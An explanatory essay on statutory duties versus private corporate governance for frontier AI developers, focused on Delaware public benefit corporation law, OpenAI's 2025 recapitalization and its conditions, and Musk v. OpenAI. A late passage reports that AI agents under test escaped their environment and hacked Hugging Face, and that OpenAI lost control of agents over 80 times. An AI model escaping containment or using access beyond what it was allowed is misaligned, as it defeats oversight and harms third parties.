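# Statutory duties or private governance for frontier AI developers

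## Charters, boards and statutes as sources of duty

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually define them by the computing power they use in training and by their revenue. Three of the best known are the American companies OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. All three profess a mission to benefit humanity. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) sets their very similar mission statements side by side before comparing the companies' legal structures. Google is an ordinary for-profit corporation, while the other two have built the mission into their structure. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can appoint most of Anthropic's directors.

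Lawyers, legislators and the companies themselves disagree about how much such arrangements can do. One side wants legislatures to set duties for frontier developers, and reasons as follows:

1. Decisions inside a frontier developer can harm people who own no part of it and have no vote in it.
2. A developer needs very large sums of money, and the people who supply them push its board towards profit.
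3. When a board gives way, hardly anyone outside the company can get a court to hold it to its mission.
4. A duty meant to protect outsiders therefore has to come from legislation, which should cover what developers disclose, who checks them, and how they arrange their ownership and finances.

The other side would leave most of this to the companies:

1. Safety work on the most capable models requires access to such models, and building them costs more than donors will give.
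2. Investors supply money on that scale only in return for profit and some control.
3. Legislatures move more slowly than the technology, and directors know more about it.
4. A company can write a mission into its charter, choose directors who take it seriously, and revise the arrangement when it works badly.
5. The law should therefore leave developers free to choose their own structure and their own investors, and let their boards govern the risks.

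Few people hold every position on either list, and some positions have better evidence than others. The two sides mostly agree about the pressure of money. Lévesque finds that three companies with three different structures all resolve conflicts between mission and finance in favour of finance. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had earlier described a mechanism for this, "amoral drift". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies it to AI companies. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company's shares because it plans to drop the company's expensive scruples. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan but sells anyway, because one vote will not decide the outcome. Directors who foresee this drop the scruples themselves to stay in control. The chapter adds that OpenAI and Anthropic shielded their boards from shareholders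 but also gave employees and key suppliers large stakes in future profits, and those groups can press for profit just as hard.

The case for private governance starts from the same facts. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) recounts that by 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that a nonprofit living on donations could not pay for frontier models. The alternative is raising money from investors. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that investors in a young technology company usually ask for board seats and for preferred shares, which carry special rights, because the investment is risky.

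Some on this side go further, arguing that a mission needs investors who can challenge its guardians. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School base this argument on the history of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission and whom it could not easily remove. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave that firm the rights in perpetuity, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent. Fried concludes that guardians of a mission work better when investors can dismiss them. The evidence is limited, since only three companies have tried guardians of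 this kind. It also bears more on the design of boards than on legislation, because a law that requires disclosure or audits does not change investors' voting rights.

In June 2026 OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework, so the debate does not simply set companies against lawmakers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision. Scholars also agree more than the two lists suggest. In an abstract featured in Legal Theory Blog's *Kovvali on Government Failure and Corporate Reform* (2026), law professor Aneil Kovvali observes that most commentators treat boardroom concern for workers or the environment as a second-best form of regulation. On this view, government would ideally address the harm directly, through rules and fines.

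If so, much depends on whether government will act. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, doubts it will, arguing in Fortune (2026) that neither Congress nor the executive branch can keep pace with AI. This is the private side's third premise, but he does not share its conclusion. He thinks a corporate form alone will not protect a mission either, and that the law should make companies set their safety policies through a documented process that courts can review.

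### Whom directors serve and who may sue

A corporation's charter is its founding legal document, formally called the certificate of incorporation in Delaware, whose law governs both OpenAI and Anthropic. The charter states the corporation's purpose, its classes of shares, and the powers of its board and shareholders. The board of directors, which sits between the owners and the managers, appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves large transactions, and is legally accountable for how it does so.

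In return, directors owe a fiduciary duty, which has two main parts. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act for the corporation and those it serves, not for their own gain. Courts enforce the duty of loyalty much more strictly, because under the business judgment rule a judge will not second-guess a business decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. For example, if a board votes to release a powerful model after reading the test results and hearing from its safety staff, and no director stands to gain personally, a judge who thinks the release reckless will still usually leave the decision alone.

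Whom directors serve depends on the type of corporation. In an ordinary one, Delaware courts expect directors to maximise the corporation's long-term value for its stockholders, and to consider other groups' interests only so far as doing so serves that end. Stockholders can enforce the duty by voting directors out or suing them.

A nonprofit corporation has no stockholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, only the directors themselves and the state's attorney general can sue to enforce those duties, a right called standing. Delaware does not extend standing to donors. This leaves one office to represent the public's interest. The legal scholar Tallarita (2024) considers attorneys general too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits, and Frazier thinks they have lost both the resources and the political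 will to hold companies to account. Still, an attorney general can sue a nonprofit that abandons its mission, while no official has a comparable claim against an ordinary corporation for dropping a slogan.

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose stockholders vote and collect profits, but whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the stockholders' interests. Delaware has offered the form since 2013. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm both use it, so the case for private governance through charters depends heavily on what the Delaware statute requires.

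### The Delaware statute, step by step

Under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit corporation must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. This can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people or interests other than stockholders as such, so companies can be as exact or as vague as they like. Anthropic's charter commits it "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", and it is hard to say which board decisions that phrase would rule out.

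Section 365(a) requires directors to manage the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. It does not rank or weight these interests. According to a Tech Policy Press article on OpenAI's restructuring, a public benefit corporation's board may therefore lawfully choose profit over purpose, even if a nonprofit picked the directors. A company that wants the mission to come first has to write that priority into its charter.

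Section 365(b) narrows the duty in two ways. First, directors owe no duty to the beneficiaries as such. A person injured by an unsafe model may have other claims against the developer, but cannot sue its directors for breaching the duty to balance. Second, the law deems directors to have met their duties to the corporation and its stockholders if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This is somewhat stronger than a presumption, though lawyers often call it one. A plaintiff can rebut a presumption with evidence, but no further evidence can change the result here once all three conditions hold.

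Section 365(c) limits directors' personal liability. Owning the company's shares does not in itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing decisions. Unless the charter says otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance has not acted disloyally or in bad faith under the rules on personal liability. This matters because Delaware allows charters to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

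Under section 366, the company must send stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit. The statement must include the objectives the board set, the standards it chose, and facts and an assessment of the company's progress. The company does not have to publish the statement or obtain outside certification.

Finally, section 367 limits who may sue to enforce the balancing duty. The stockholders bringing the action must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they file or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less than 2%. The dollar test therefore makes suing easier only in listed companies worth more than $100 million. In a company worth $100 billion, plaintiffs would need $2 billion of stock if it were private, but only $2 million, or 0.002%, if it were listed. Anthropic's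 stock-market listing in November 2026 thus allowed many more of its stockholders to meet the ownership requirement. A campaign group could meet it in a listed PBC by buying $2 million of stock, but for a derivative suit (one that a stockholder brings on the company's behalf) it must also have held shares when the board made the decision it is challenging, and it would still have to get past section 365(b).

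These provisions are current. Delaware amended its corporation law effective 1 August 2026, but Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists changes to only three other sections.

For thirteen years, practitioners had almost no guidance beyond the statutory text. The first decision to address the duties of PBC directors came on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. The company, MPower Financing, was short of cash and close to breaching the terms of its debt. Two existing lenders offered new money on terms that would raise their combined ownership from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued after a special committee of independent directors took advice, checked the market for alternatives and accepted the offer.

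Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that a sale of control in an ordinary corporation triggers the *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 case. Directors must then seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders, and courts examine their process more closely than usual. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty, because pursuing price alone contradicts their duty to balance three interests. It left open whether a modified form of closer scrutiny might apply. It dismissed the claims under section 365(b). The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was independent and had attacked only its search for a better price, not its balancing of the three interests. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing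 Public Benefit Corporations* that a board which acts on good information, without conflicts and with a rational purpose should enjoy "significant protection and flexibility".

The ruling confirms that directors of a PBC may accept less money for the sake of the mission even when they sell the company, which ordinary directors may not. That weakens an older criticism, which *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports, that the PBC form is nearly redundant because the business judgment rule already protects directors who care about more than profit. But the same protection also covers directors who favor money over the mission. The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* were investors who wanted a better price. A stockholder who accused a board of sacrificing safety for revenue would face the same three conditions, which a well-advised board can satisfy with independent directors and careful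 minutes. More case law may follow, since the law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to, but Weil still calls decisions on their directors' duties scarce.

### How a statutory duty differs

A public benefit corporation's obligations come from a statute, but that statute applies only to companies that choose this legal form. The statutory duties in dispute would apply to developers whether they wanted them or not. These duties differ from charter commitments in four ways.

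| | Commitment in a charter | Statutory duty on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | Founders, and later the board and investors | A legislature |
| Who can change it | The board and the stockholders, by the vote that corporate law or the charter requires | The legislature, or Congress where it displaces state law |
| Whom it binds | The company that adopted it | Every developer that fits the legal definition |
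| Who enforces it | Stockholders with a large enough stake; for a nonprofit, its directors and the attorney general | The official or agency that the statute names, with the penalties it sets |

A mission in a company's charter is easier to change than its solemn language suggests. Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations set no special majority for deleting the public benefit from a charter, so the ordinary amendment procedure applies unless the company has adopted a stricter one. Legislatures can also repeal statutes, but they have to do so in public, and a developer's investors cannot do it for them.

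The third point may matter most in a competitive industry, because a company that binds itself takes on a burden its rivals can avoid. Gioino notes that when Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI to found companies, neither installed guardians of the kind OpenAI had. A statute puts the same burden on every company above its threshold, which removes the disadvantage among those companies, but not against developers in other countries.

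The enforcement advantage of statutes is easy to overstate. If attorneys general lack the staff to police a handful of nonprofits, they will also lack the staff to enforce a state AI law, unless that law funds the work. Frazier proposes moving the task to a federal authority with a proper budget. Some cases also mix public enforcement with duties that don't come from a statute. In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring, so public officials can hold that one company to terms no legislature wrote.

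### Three kinds of duty

Legislative proposals often combine duties that have little in common. A transparency duty requires a developer to publish or report something. California already has such a law, and *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI may have broken it. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, but according to the group it had not done so for its latest releases. The allegation is unproven, but it illustrates the difference a statute makes, since without one the complaint would have been about a broken promise. Corporate law does little to make up for the lack of a statute. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, said that it is very hard to judge how well a company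 is governed when it has to make so little public (*As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker, 2026).

A public oversight duty requires an outsider to examine the developer, and sometimes allows the outsider to stop it. Illinois has enacted the first requirement for annual third-party audits of large AI models. A proposal from Brookings, the Washington research institute, would go further and require a government licence for every frontier model, based on audits by approved independent firms.

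A capital-structure duty governs a company's ownership, control rights, reserves or insurance. Frazier, for example, proposes that frontier developers incorporate under a federal charter instead of a state one, and that a single authority such as Congress review and approve their corporate structure.

Some proposals fall between these categories. Fan and Nguyen would amend corporate law to require every AI startup's board to have an AI safety committee, which would dictate how the board is organised but not who owns the company. Such proposals regulate the company itself because rules about AI products do not govern the choices people make inside the organisations that build them, a point that Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional law, makes about rules like those in the EU's AI Act.

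The financial argument for private governance is much stronger against some duties than others. Publishing a risk assessment takes no votes or profits from investors. An annual audit involves a fee and may cause some delay, and a licence requirement could hold up a product the developer depends on for revenue. Requiring federal approval of a developer's structure would affect the financing itself, because investors would have to wait for an official to accept the rights they had negotiated.

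## OpenAI's nonprofit control and the conditions set by two attorneys general

Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, founded it as a charity in 2015 with Elon Musk and several others. OpenAI's filing with California's charity registry includes its Delaware certificate of incorporation as a non-stock corporation (OpenAI, 2017). The directors could overrule every manager. As in any Delaware nonprofit, only the directors or an attorney general could sue to defend the mission, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

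The attorneys general of Delaware and California had that power. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of any Delaware nonprofit, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. Frazier compares OpenAI's mission to a contract with both states. He adds that courts in either state may look beyond the text of the founding documents to decide whether a nonprofit has kept to its purpose, so executives' public remarks can count as evidence. In 2019, for example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the goal was to make sure AGI goes well for the world, not to be the ones to build it.

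That same year OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money that donors would not give. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and any profit above that cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". The nonprofit also reserved the right to govern AGI, so Microsoft, which invested its first $1 billion in 2019, obtained rights only to pre-AGI technology. No investor could formally overrule the nonprofit's board, but Microsoft gained informal influence as the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's computing power, a role reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

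### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of the board's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo came from outside the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The four did not need anyone else's approval to dismiss him. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) explains that Delaware judges nonprofit directors by largely the same standards as directors of ordinary companies, but thinks OpenAI's layered structure and strong mission may have complicated the directors' duty of loyalty.

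The directors gave few details at the time. More came out in 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Jurors also watched a recording in which a former director who had voted for the dismissal spoke of a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, 2026). Sutskever said he had been weighing his concerns about Altman for about a year.

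Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered Altman a new laboratory and offered his colleagues jobs there. Reuters reported that investors were considering suing the board. Altman returned five days after his removal, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* notes. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

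The directors backed down, without any court order, because they would otherwise have had little left to govern. Much of a frontier developer's value lies in people who can resign, and Microsoft could hire those people and supply the computing power they needed. Many employees also held a share in future profits, so they had a financial reason to want stability. A board's right to dismiss a chief executive gives it much less power when the staff and the main supplier side with the chief executive.

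Still, those five days support only limited conclusions. The directors accused Altman of a lack of candour, not of putting profit before safety, so employees never had to choose between a safety argument and their own interests. The board also did not try to stop a product, and staff who would resign over a popular leader might well accept a month's delay to a model. The board explained itself badly, and a better prepared one might have held out. The episode does suggest a further advantage of rules that bind every developer, because engineers who dislike a delay cannot escape it by joining a rival.

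### From the 2024 plan to the 2025 recapitalization

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control, saying it needed ordinary shares to raise enough money. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, while the nonprofit would hold a minority of the PBC's shares and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the coalition Not For Private Gain, explains that the attorneys general oversee the business through their authority over the charity, so once the charity lost control, only stockholders could have acted against a PBC that grossly disregarded the mission. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, signed the statement along with staff of two advocacy groups.

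Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, when news of the conversion appeared. She hired outside counsel and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In April 2025, researchers, lawyers and former employees urged both officials to intervene. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, not to build it, and that giving up control would breach the directors' duty to the public.

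OpenAI changed course on 5 May 2025. In a letter to Bonta's office that month, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit would remain in control and become a significant shareholder in the PBC. In a second letter, the Not For Private Gain coalition objected that the PBC's directors would not have to put the mission first unless the company's charter required it. The power to appoint directors gives limited control over what they do if it doesn't include the power to set their priorities.

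OpenAI completed its recapitalization on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The recapitalization also removed the caps on investors' profits. The comparison below relies mainly on the coalition's analysis.

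| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors of the business | The nonprofit, which managed the business itself | Stockholders, with the nonprofit in a minority | The nonprofit alone |
| Who can overrule them | The nonprofit, on anything | Stockholders, by the usual votes and lawsuits | The nonprofit, on safety and security and on major changes to the company |
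| When the mission comes before profit | In every decision | Never automatically | In safety and security decisions |
| Whether the nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No, beyond its general powers |
| What the nonprofit owns | About 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the caps | Shares reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26% of the shares, plus a right to more if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years |

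### The conditions, clause by clause

Both attorneys general agreed not to object to the deal, provided OpenAI met certain conditions. Bonta set out his in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract of 28 clauses dated 27 October. Jennings set out hers in a Statement of No Objection a day later. Most conditions appear in both documents, so the clause numbers below refer to the California memorandum.

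**Appointing and removing directors (clauses 2 and 7).** The Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. Both powers last as long as the Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which its board can give up. The PBC needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell the company or its material assets, or create most new kinds of shares that vote on directors. The consent requirement makes the mission harder to delete than it would be under Delaware's statute alone.

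Not For Private Gain found in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that stockholders, as well as the Foundation, can remove directors. This takes a two-thirds vote, and stockholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and holdings are those of October 2025, investors seeking to remove a director whom the Foundation supports would need Microsoft's 27% and about 84% of the shares not held by Microsoft or the Foundation. That would be difficult, but it becomes easier whenever a new issue of shares dilutes the Foundation's stake.

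According to David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, dismissing OpenAI's chief executive now takes two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors, where a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an item in an e-commerce newsletter, reports his analysis. The higher threshold alone would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023, since all three outside directors voted against him. The change of board may matter more, because PBC directors must normally balance the mission against investors' interests. The Foundation could replace directors who refused to act, but that extra step would take time, and the outcome in 2023 was decided within days.

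Clause 8 requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This partly answers the coalition's objection of May 2025. For all other decisions, directors still have their ordinary duty to balance the mission with other interests.

A lot therefore depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. The clause includes every decision of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee but does not otherwise define the term. Delaying a model because it can help people build weapons clearly counts, but lobbying against a safety law may not, and the coalition regrets that the clause does not cover lobbying explicitly. Even where the clause applies, it does not necessarily lead to caution. A director may sincerely believe that humanity benefits if OpenAI releases a model before a less careful rival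 does, and a court would be reluctant to question that belief.

Clause 4 requires the PBC to publish the OpenAI Charter, which is a statement of principles rather than the company's legal charter. OpenAI promises in the Charter to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. But the coalition notes that this promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate of incorporation.

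**The power to stop a release (clauses 9 to 11 and 13).** The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the PBC. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the PBC's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors, but may not be a director. The committee can require the PBC to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. A contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, and Bonta's office must receive a copy.

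This is the strongest power in the agreement, because it lets a few people without a seat on the company's board stop its main product. Its scope is hard to judge from outside because the memorandum leaves the details to a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. The committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. Clause 13 should help them, since it requires the PBC to supply the staff and technology the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and gives the Foundation's board the final word if the two disagree.

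Under clauses 17 to 20, the Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction of its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to review these transactions at the Foundation's expense, which partly addresses the problem of understaffed attorneys general. The notice doesn't give him a veto, so if he objects, he has three weeks to negotiate or go to court.

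Senior PBC staff must also be available to meet with his office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available to do so twice a year. The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware's statute requires.

**Breach (clauses 22, 24, 27 and 28).** The memorandum sets no fine or automatic consequence for a breach. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Bonta would have to ask a judge to enforce it, much as a party to a contract would. He reserved all his rights, so he keeps his existing powers over charities. His decision not to object depended on OpenAI's information being complete, so he might try to reopen the deal if that information turned out to be false. Unwinding the deal would be very difficult, however, now that investors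 have put in money on the new terms.

### Whether the nonprofit controls the company

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the Foundation's control "illusory" when OpenAI announced the deal. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes him as saying there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business. The only prominent attempt by then was the board's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023.

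Other critics focus on who sits on the boards. When OpenAI closed the deal, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Clause 14 required the Foundation to have, within a year, one more director who served only the Foundation. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published on the deal's first anniversary, notes that OpenAI met this requirement about six weeks early, when it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026. The Foundation's board can remove directors of the PBC, but nine of its eleven members are also PBC directors.

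OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to keep mission and commercial success together and, in its account of its structure, "to avoid fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, since two hostile boards could paralyse a company, and directors who attend the PBC's meetings know more about the business than outsiders would. But a director who owes one duty to the public and another partly to investors has to remember which one applies when. The memorandum's remedy is annual training. Not For Private Gain also raises the possibility that, if most directors are loyal to the PBC first, the Foundation's appointment power mainly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover bid from Musk.

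Financial interests may also affect the directors' independence. Clause 15 requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, but lets the PBC's board decide who qualifies. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, about two months after the memorandum OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo hold shares. The Foundation's right to extra shares pays out only if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold, and the coalition worries that this could bias the safety committee towards speed.

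Despite these criticisms, the coalition judged the outcome much better than the original proposal. It counted 20 concessions in the two agreements and thought the most important was that the mission takes priority in safety decisions. The Foundation gained a great deal relative to the December 2024 plan, but relative to the 2019 structure it lost day-to-day management of the business, the right to govern AGI, and all profits above the caps. The coalition still calls the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

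There is now some evidence that the committee uses its powers. At the Musk trial in May 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes this testimony as encouraging, but notes that the public does not know which models the committee delayed or why. The testimony weakens Weissman's claim but does not refute it, because the company's acceptance of short delays is little evidence of how it would respond if the committee blocked an important product for months.

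The committee faced a harder test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The coalition argues that the committee exists to oversee decisions about how to test and supervise such agents. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation, but has not said whether the committee knew of the earlier warning signs. The memorandum explicitly gives the committee power to halt releases, but these agents did their damage before any release. The committee's authority over "model development" should cover testing, but it is a power to oversee and review, and how much the committee could stop depends on the unpublished contract.

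In September 2026 the coalition reviewed the 20 commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight because little or nothing public contradicted it. It rated three as potentially broken: the priority of safety, the Foundation's resources, and the independence of the PBC's board. It found no public sign of staff dedicated to helping the Foundation oversee the company. The deadlines for the second Foundation-only director and the first annual report had not yet passed. Christiano's appointment satisfied the director requirement. These are a critic's judgments, but OpenAI could settle many of the open questions by publishing the contracts.

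### Regulation of one company by negotiation

These conditions combine private governance with public oversight, and are probably best described as regulation of a single company by negotiation. As in corporate self-government, a board appoints directors and a committee reviews models. But OpenAI accepted the rules because two attorneys general could otherwise have challenged its transaction, and they can sue if it breaks the rules. The conditions include all three kinds of duty that legislators debate: a public report, supervision by outsiders, and limits on who controls the shares.

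This method let the officials deal with details that a general law would struggle to reach, such as which board the safety committee belongs to and who may chair it. They also finished about a year after Jennings opened her review. But their leverage came from OpenAI's history as a charity and its wish to restructure, so they could not have demanded the same from Google, which no charity controls. Most of that leverage disappeared once the deal closed, and a future attorney general could agree with OpenAI to end the memorandum without a public vote.

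Negotiation also lets officials bargain for things that have little to do with the mission. The memorandum's opening pages praise OpenAI's contribution to Californian jobs, and its first clause keeps both headquarters in the state. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) lists the promise to stay in California alongside the protection of charitable assets and safety. Nobody outside the talks can know whether Bonta gave up anything to get that promise. Before the deal, Frazier had objected that two state officials should not be making such a consequential decision at all.

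Both officials have acted since the Hugging Face attack. Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September 2026 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Delaware's Department of Justice has also served one, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). On 16 November Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards.

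The complaint also suggests that OpenAI's promise to share information had achieved little. Clause 18 of the memorandum commits OpenAI to giving Bonta's office "timely information about its operations". Bonta now alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with mostly public material and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

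Bonta bases his claims on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which also apply to companies with no charitable past and offer remedies that the memorandum lacks. He wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the fine would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for a company of this size. The court could count far more violations if it treated each misled customer as a separate one, but the orders and the surrender of profits are likely to matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

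## What the court decided in Musk v. OpenAI

In August 2024, while the attorneys general were reviewing OpenAI's plans, Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI in the federal district court in northern California. Musk had given the charity about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and he accused the defendants of turning it into a business for private gain. By November 2024 his complaint, formally *Musk v. Altman*, contained 26 claims and also named Microsoft as a defendant. Musk's own AI company, xAI, had joined him as a plaintiff, and OpenAI argued throughout that he was using the court to hurt a competitor.

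Musk's central claim was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a specific charitable purpose, and the recipient must use it for that purpose. Musk said he gave his money on the conditions that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that its technology would be open source, so others could freely use and build on it. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had kept a benefit obtained at his expense, and he accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting OpenAI's breach of trust by investing in the company.

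According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay OpenAI's nonprofit up to $150 billion if Musk had won. Musk also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to dismantle the for-profit company. WIRED's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI* adds that he wanted the court to go on supervising OpenAI's compliance with its mission.

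### The 2025 ruling on an injunction

In November 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have stopped OpenAI's planned conversion until the trial. A plaintiff must normally show that he will probably win, that he will suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours him, and that the order would serve the public interest. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied the request on 4 March 2025 in *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

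Musk failed on the first requirement because Gonzalez Rogers called his chances of proving a charitable trust a "toss-up". He had no contract or gift agreement, only emails and social media posts. In September 2017 he had told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a nonprofit, and Altman had replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But other evidence suggested that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself.

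The judge thought that if a trust existed, the other requirements favoured Musk. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation stated that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person", and Altman and Brockman had promised not to use the company to enrich themselves. She therefore saw nothing unfair in freezing OpenAI's corporate form, as long as the case moved quickly. She also agreed that using tax-deductible donations to fund a conversion into a for-profit company would cause irreparable harm. But she noted that Musk's later offer of $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets undermined his claim to be preventing such harm.

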